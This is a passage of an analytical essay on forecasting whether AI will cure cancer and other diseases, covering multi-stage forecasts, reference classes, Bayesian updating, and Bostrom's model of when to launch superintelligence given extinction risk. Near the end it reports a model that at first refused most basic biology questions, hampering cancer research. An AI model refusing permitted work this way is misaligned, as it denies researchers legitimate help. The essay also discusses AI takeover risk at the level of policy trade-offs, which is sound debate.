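### Objections to multiplying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of superintelligence, made the best-known criticism of this method, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. After Trump had passed four of the stages, by Silver's numbers he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

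Yudkowsky thinks the method goes wrong in three ways: people forget that the stages are linked, leave out other routes to the same result, and avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%.

**Linked stages.** Suppose medicine is equally likely to be a good or a bad problem for AI. If it's a good one, each of four stages has a 90% chance of succeeding, and if it's a bad one, each has a 10% chance. The chance that all four succeed is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2, or 33%. Each stage has a 50% chance overall, but multiplying those four chances gives only 6%, because it ignores that each success makes it more likely that the problem is a good one. The numbers to multiply are each stage's chance given that the earlier stages succeeded, which are 0.5, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90.

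The same applies to the cancer forecast. If researchers have found very effective treatments for the deadliest cancers, trials will be smaller and patients will be keen to join, so it would be a mistake to use the 0.4 drawn from the record of ordinary drugs. Raising the inputs for testing and treatment to 0.6 each would nearly double the cautious forecast, to 13%. But links can also lower a forecast. If AI produced hundreds of excellent drugs at once, their trials would compete for the same hospitals and volunteers, and some would finish late.

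Such a world is hard to imagine accurately before it exists, and AI forecasters may not help much yet. Every input to a staged forecast after the first is conditional, and Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

**Missing routes.** Earlier diagnosis could also reduce cancer deaths, or weaker AI could turn out to be enough. If such routes had a 5% chance of halving deaths independently of the main one, the cautious forecast would rise from 7% to about 12%. The forecast about colds shows how easy it is to overlook a route. A rival AI gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5 to 10%, both close to the first AI's estimate. But the first AI had called the goal extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If all three assumed no such acceleration,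 their agreement is weak evidence about a world with powerful AI.

Ten stages with a 0.8 chance each give an overall chance of about 0.11, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. A forecaster can guard against this by checking that the parts agree with the whole. If testing is divided into recruitment, follow-up and review, each needs a chance of about 0.74 on average to give the original 0.4. If 0.74 looks too low for each part, then 0.4 was too low for testing. Optimists can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to success and slightly overrating each one.

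Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether. His worst example was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of whether future doctors could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his probabilities were conditional, that he knew of no other route worth counting, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted to one error of the third kind. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of ruining the plan.

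Kaufman thinks going through the steps protects people from planning as if everything will go well. He points out that businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and that it works fairly well. A better example here is drug development, where the industry's figure of one in 15 comes from multiplying the measured pass rates for each stage. The method is reliable when the inputs are measurements like these, but when they are guesses, it is mainly useful for finding where two people disagree.

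### Starting from similar cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a school course in Israel. His colleagues each guessed that they would need about two more years. Then he asked the one expert in the group how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. He had known this and had still guessed two years himself, but the team took eight.

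Kahneman and Amos Tversky concluded that a forecaster should first find out how a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, turned out, and then adjust for what is special about the new case. A forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* does much the same, setting a baseline from historical data before he adjusts it for current conditions. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) outlines the "Ten Commandments" of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters. One is to balance the record of similar cases against the details of the present one.

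The difficulty is choosing the class. Three reasonable choices for cancer give very different answers:

- In its own history, the American cancer death rate took more than 30 years to fall by 34% from its 1991 peak, and it has never come close to halving in 12 years.
- Deaths from some other diseases have fallen much faster once doctors had an excellent treatment. The American death rate from tuberculosis fell by about three quarters between 1945 and 1955, and AIDS deaths fell by nearly half in a single year.
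- Of the people who set a date for the end of a common disease, none was right.

A causal argument can help to choose between them. Tuberculosis and AIDS each have a single cause, a microbe that one combination of drugs can attack in almost every patient. Cancer would behave like them only if AI found treatments that worked against many kinds of tumour. Someone who expects such treatments has a good reason to look at tuberculosis, but has to defend that expectation as well as cite the tuberculosis figures.

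Earlier expert forecasts also serve as a reference class for new ones. USC Schaeffer Center's *Prospects for Future Advances in Alzheimers Disease* (2024) reports that experts judged ten breakthroughs each at least 70% likely by 2037. Specialists in 2001 were far less optimistic about five earlier advances, and none of those arrived. The new experts know much more about the disease, but the 2001 specialists also knew much more than their predecessors. A sensible forecast would be noticeably fewer than seven of the ten.

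### One update, worked through

A causal argument also implies results that people can check. For example, if AI is getting much better at choosing targets, a larger share of drugs should pass Phase II, where the industry average is 28%. Suppose AI will either double this rate to 56% or leave it unchanged.

The first step is to set a base rate. Since the 1980s drug companies have adopted at least four major new methods: automated screening, mass production of test molecules, mice with human disease genes, and human genetic evidence. Only genetic evidence is clearly associated with a much higher success rate, which gives a base rate of one in four, or odds of 1 to 3. This number is only a starting point, because the set of methods is tiny and someone else would choose a different set.

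Now suppose that ten drugs with targets chosen by recent AI finish Phase II, and six pass. Each pass is twice as likely if AI has doubled the rate (56% against 28%). Each failure is only 0.61 times as likely (44% against 72%). Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by all ten of these ratios:

1/3 × 2⁶ × 0.61⁴ ≈ 3

The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour, so the chance that AI has doubled the rate rises from 25% to 75%. Someone who started at 10% would now be at about 50%, and someone who started at 50% would be at 90%.

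This changes the cancer forecast only modestly, because good results on targets don't make trials faster or get drugs to patients. Suppose the chance of finding the treatments in time is 0.8 if AI has doubled the rate and 0.4 if it hasn't. The weighted average is 0.5 before the results, as in the cautious forecast, and 0.7 afterwards, which raises the whole forecast from 7% to 10%.

The result also depends on seeing every trial. If companies had quietly dropped four more drugs that failed, the real record would be six passes in 14. The odds that AI had doubled the rate would then rise by a factor of only 1.2, to a 29% chance. Anyone who relies on press releases could easily miss those failures and count six passes in 10.

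### Forecasters with something at stake

Amodei made his promise while selling shares. It should raise a forecast only to the extent that he would have been less likely to make it if cures weren't coming. Suppose he would promise cures 95% of the time if they were coming and 80% of the time if they weren't. Hearing the promise then multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and raises a 7% forecast to about 8%. The promise provides almost no evidence even if he is honest, because someone who sincerely believes in his company would make it in either case.

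Other people can check his argument, so the share sale is no reason to dismiss it. Very effective drugs do need smaller trials, but past successes took longer to test than the one year he expects.

Amodei's record is also worth checking, although it mostly concerns AI itself. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions by various people had come true. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code was one of the misses. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five is a very small sample. Todd, who compared many more forecasts, found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. The site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near miss. For patients, a year's delay matters much less than whether the cure arrives at all.

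The critics have interests as well. In Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, drug company executives argue that AI can't bypass long trials and approvals. They know far more about trials than Amodei does, but knowing how to get a drug through trials is also part of their companies' advantage over newcomers. Dave Ricks's interest is harder to judge. His company, Eli Lilly, sells a drug for Alzheimer's disease and would lose those sales if a rival cured it, but it would gain if AI made its own research cheaper. Whatever his interest, his claim that human trials take the longest is correct.

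Marcus, who has built much of his public reputation on criticising AI companies, compared the video with the promises of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also pointed out that cancer is more than one disease. Only the second point is evidence about how long a cure would take, because having many diseases to treat makes the stage of finding treatments harder.

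People are most informative when they say something that goes against their usual position. Eric Topol has spent years promoting AI in medicine, so when he calls the deadline "impossible", that should count for more than the same word from a lifelong sceptic. He didn't give a probability, which would have made his judgement more informative still.

Betting is another way to reward accuracy. Tangermann (2026), in *Kalshi Defends Plan to Bet on Lives of Cancer Patients*, reports that the prediction market Kalshi plans to offer bets on the results of drug trials. Prices across many trials could show whether traders expect drugs made with AI to do better than others. But a trader may work on the trial or own shares in the drug's maker, so a market doesn't remove conflicts of interest altogether.

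### What to watch from 2027 to 2030

A good indicator has an uncertain outcome, and learning that outcome would change the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding such indicators on whether AI will cause human extinction. Its researchers interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecasts. For events due by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites. The group was small, and nobody knows yet whether its members will change their minds as they predicted.

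The same calculation works for cures. Suppose a forecast stands at 10%, and a spectacular result with a 1% chance of occurring would raise it to 50%. Watching for that result would move the forecast up or down by less than one percentage point on average. An ordinary result might have a 40% chance of occurring, and would raise the forecast to 16% if it occurred and lower it to 6% if it didn't. Watching for that one would move the forecast by almost five points on average.

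In both cases the possible new forecasts average out to the present 10%. This is a useful check on honesty, because a forecaster who would raise their forecast if a trial succeeded must lower it if the trial fails.

Some familiar statistics change too slowly to be useful. The median time in clinical development describes drugs that mostly entered trials a decade ago, so it could stay near ten years even after new trials had become much faster. Enrolment time should change sooner. Alzheimer's trials will produce plenty of results. Shimabukuro cites a count of 158 treatments in trials in 2026, 36 of them in Phase III.

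The thresholds below are judgements, and several indicators overlap. Rentosertib's success, for example, should count only once, either on its own or as one of the ten drugs with targets chosen by AI.

| Date | Indicator | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The FDA approves zasocitinib | Almost no change, because the AI was old and the target known | Slightly down |
| End of 2027 | Independent evaluators find that AI could replace all the human researchers at a leading AI company | Up, but only for the arrival of AI | Slightly down |
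| End of 2028 | Enrolling patients takes less than 10 months, compared with 16.3 in 2025 | Up for all four diseases | Down |
| Early 2029 | GB-0895 succeeds in both asthma trials | Slightly up, for the design of molecules | Slightly down |
| October 2029 | Rentosertib clearly protects the lungs in Phase III | Up, for the choice of targets | Down |
| End of 2029 | At least half of ten or more drugs with targets chosen by AI pass Phase II | Up | Down if the rate is near 28%; no change if fewer than ten have finished |
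| End of 2029 | A drug slows Alzheimer's disease by at least 60% in a trial of 500 or more people | Strongly up for Alzheimer's, slightly for the others | Down for Alzheimer's |
| End of 2030 | In an early trial, most patients with a common cancer that has spread go into complete remission for a year | Strongly up for cancer | Strongly down, because little time would remain for testing |
| End of 2030 | The US cancer death rate falls by at least 4% in one year | Up | Almost no change, because the new treatments would still be in trials |

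## What the forecasts imply for how fast to build advanced AI

If superintelligence would bring cures, delaying it would mean more people die of diseases it could have cured. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI faster, talk about an "invisible graveyard" of people AI could have saved, according to the Center for Humane Technology podcast. Forecasts of cures therefore affect how much danger from AI people are willing to accept.

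In 2023, when campaigners were calling for a moratorium on AI development, Cotra and Piper's *The costs of caution* described what people would lose from a delay. About 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent. Tens of thousands of top researchers work on these problems, and AI could add hundreds of millions of better ones. The essay argues that if humans alone would have cured cancer in 2200, there is a good chance of a cure within years of such AI arriving. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best hope of living much longer. She still wanted to slow AI development, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high.

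Piper has since become sceptical about the medical side. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) reports Piper's argument that language models are good at tasks whose results people can verify, but that curing cancer involves many tasks whose results they can't.

### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for arguing that preventing human extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because so many people could live in the future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) addresses the narrower question of what timing would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

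He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. After superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, launching now gives people more years on average than never launching as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. It doesn't follow that a 97% risk is acceptable, since waiting might make the launch safer.

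Nearly all the gain comes from stopping ageing. Bostrom calculates that the limit would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life. Curing the four diseases Amodei named would add about seven years to American life expectancy. If everyone gained seven years, the limit would be 15%, or 5% if there were only a 30% chance of developing the cures.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting. The risk of catastrophe starts at p and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. Meanwhile people die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year, which a successful launch cuts to m₁ = 1/1,400. The best time to wait is

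t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting is worthwhile while it removes more risk of catastrophe than it adds in deaths from other causes. The table shows some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
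| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk from AI is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls quickly, a short wait makes AI safe enough. If it hardly falls, waiting adds very little safety, and people die in the meantime.

In a later version, safety research goes fastest just after companies have built AI that could match humans, because researchers can then study the real system. Bostrom therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for a few months or years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests and finds that the decision to launch should depend on their results instead of a fixed date.

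### How much the medical assumptions matter

Slow clinical trials barely affect Bostrom's results, because a year's delay in AI delays the cures by a year however long the trials take. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch is eight months if the cures come immediately and nine months if they come ten years after launch.

The size of the benefit matters much more. If superintelligence added seven years of life instead of more than a thousand, the eight months would become 18 years. Someone who expects AI to cure the major diseases but not ageing should therefore be far more patient than Bostrom's main results suggest.

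His constant death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. At a rate of 1/40, 2.5% of people, or about 205 million, would die each year. The real number is about 60 million, because most people are young and will die much later. With the real death rate, the formula gives a wait of nearly 12 years instead of eight months. The right answer is somewhat lower, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

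### How much safety a year's delay must buy

A simpler calculation needs only three inputs, which are illustrations:

- 60 million people die each year.
- The cures would prevent half of these deaths.
- The forecast of cures has a 30% chance of being right.

Each year of delay then causes an average of 60 million × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9 million deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so 9 million deaths are equivalent to an extra 0.11 percentage points of extinction risk. A year's delay saves lives overall if it lowers the risk by more than that, for example from 5% to 4.8%.

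| Assumptions | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 million | 0.11 points |
| The forecast has a 7% chance, the cautious figure for halving cancer deaths | 2.1 million | 0.03 points |
| Slower or narrower AI would save two thirds of the 9 million anyway | 3 million | 0.04 points |
| The cures would certainly prevent every death | 60 million | 0.73 points |

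Even the last row, which is more optimistic than any forecast here, comes to less than one percentage point. So anyone who thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by a full point should favour the delay.

Counting lives treats all deaths as equal. Counting years of life instead lowers the break-even from 0.11 to 0.04 points, because a person saved from cancer gains about 15 years, while the average person would lose 40 to extinction. If the cures also stopped ageing, people who died waiting would lose centuries, and the break-even would rise again. Counting future generations would make the break-even far lower. The calculation does not show whether a delay would reduce the risk at all.

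### Would narrower AI bring the same cures?

The harm from delaying superintelligence depends on how many cures it would add to those that slower or narrower AI would bring anyway. Javorsky would rather fund specialised medical tools. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, she cited software that predicts whether a drug is toxic and software that helps surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. She contrasted the $540 billion going into the race to superintelligence in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget. But investors who gave up on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily put their money into cancer research.

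In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, Thayer (2026) wants AI companies to turn from self-improving AI to curing cancer. This could lead to few extra deaths if today's AI is good enough for most of the work. One use for it might be detecting cancer earlier. Demsas notes that nearly all women with breast cancer that hasn't spread survive five years, compared with about a third once it has spread to other parts of the body. The gap overstates the benefit of screening, though, because survival is counted from diagnosis, so finding a cancer earlier lengthens it even if the patient doesn't live any longer.

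Accelerationists reply that narrow tools can't do enough. In a discussion of *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, its writer argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large plants for making liquid helium. He expects AI agents that can do many kinds of jobs to help medicine much more than AlphaFold. He also thinks these agents can't be useful without being dangerous, because the same qualities make them both.

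He is probably right that general agents will matter more than any single tool. Claude has already designed proteins using specialised programs. But Claude isn't a superintelligence, and researchers could do much more with agents like it even if companies stopped making them more capable. Narrow tools can also be dangerous, since a model that designs viruses could help someone start a pandemic.

This disagreement is mainly about medicine, so evidence can help settle it. If today's AI agents soon find much better drug targets, waiting for superintelligence will cause fewer deaths than now seems likely. Bostrom accepts the same reasoning for ageing. He writes that if people became confident that other methods would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

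### Whether people would live to enjoy the cures

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the number of diseases it could cure doesn't matter. Under Bostrom's formula, never launching is also best if the risk is 99% and safety research makes no progress.

Others think the danger is smaller. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who gives 1 to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk that AI takes over. To reach the break-even of 0.11 percentage points, a year's delay would have to remove about a ninth of a 1% risk, or less than one part in 300 of a 40% risk. These figures assume a takeover would kill everyone, though some people might survive one.

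*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* puts the risk of extinction very low and argues that delay would hardly reduce it. It also points out that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them and learned from the failures. This is a good reason to keep using today's AI, but it is less convincing for a system that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

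He would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. He says a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, but at the present rate about 600 million people would die from all causes in that time. With the inputs used above, a decade's delay would lead to 90 million additional deaths. A 1.1-point cut in the risk of extinction would offset them, so the trade he rejects is almost even.

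He also argues that AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would be powerful enough to cure ageing. It may well have that ability, but people who fear losing control of AI doubt that it would choose to help.

A pause could increase the danger too. Bostrom warns that it might move development to less careful countries or into military programmes. AI could also advance explosively after the pause if chips and algorithms kept improving during it. He sees fewer problems with the leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but such leads now last only a few months. Better evidence from drug trials won't resolve these disagreements about risk and politics.

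### Who should decide, and for whom

Emma Pierson, an AI professor whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives women a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40. She is 35 and has had her ovaries removed to protect her against cancer. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, but says she would cheer for more powerful AI if a cure were its only result. She would wait longer for a cure if that let people approach AI more carefully and not "lose the things that make cancer worth curing", as quoted in Transformer.

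Bostrom writes that sick people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. Pierson's choice shows that people at high risk may care about more than their own survival. An accelerationist can answer that anyone who delays superintelligence also makes that choice for patients with only months to live, many of whom would choose differently. But anyone who launches it makes the choice for everyone else, including healthy people who don't want to take the risk.

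Making AI safer can also help medical research. Pierson describes how Anthropic, worried about biological weapons, at first prevented its Fable 5 model from answering most basic biology questions. This made it less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Better safeguards could have let researchers use it sooner.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's model literally, even though it leaves out future generations and most of what people care about besides their own lives. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objects that people want happy lives for their children and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the model's moral view as a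 whole, but that it may be part of a better one.

Giving weight to future generations favours caution if extinction would leave the universe empty. The accelerationist essay argues in reply that AI that replaced humans might build its own civilisation, and that nobody can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years. Whether an AI civilisation would make up for the loss of humanity is a question of values. But caring about future people doesn't rule out every risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of AI against other threats to humanity and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

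Some objections would remain even if AI were safe and cured every disease. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people fear losing their agency and purpose, which no cure would restore. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an accelerationist accepts that people may lose the world they grew up in, but would happily trade it for prosperity, as earlier generations did. Those generations, however, mostly did so without risking human extinction.
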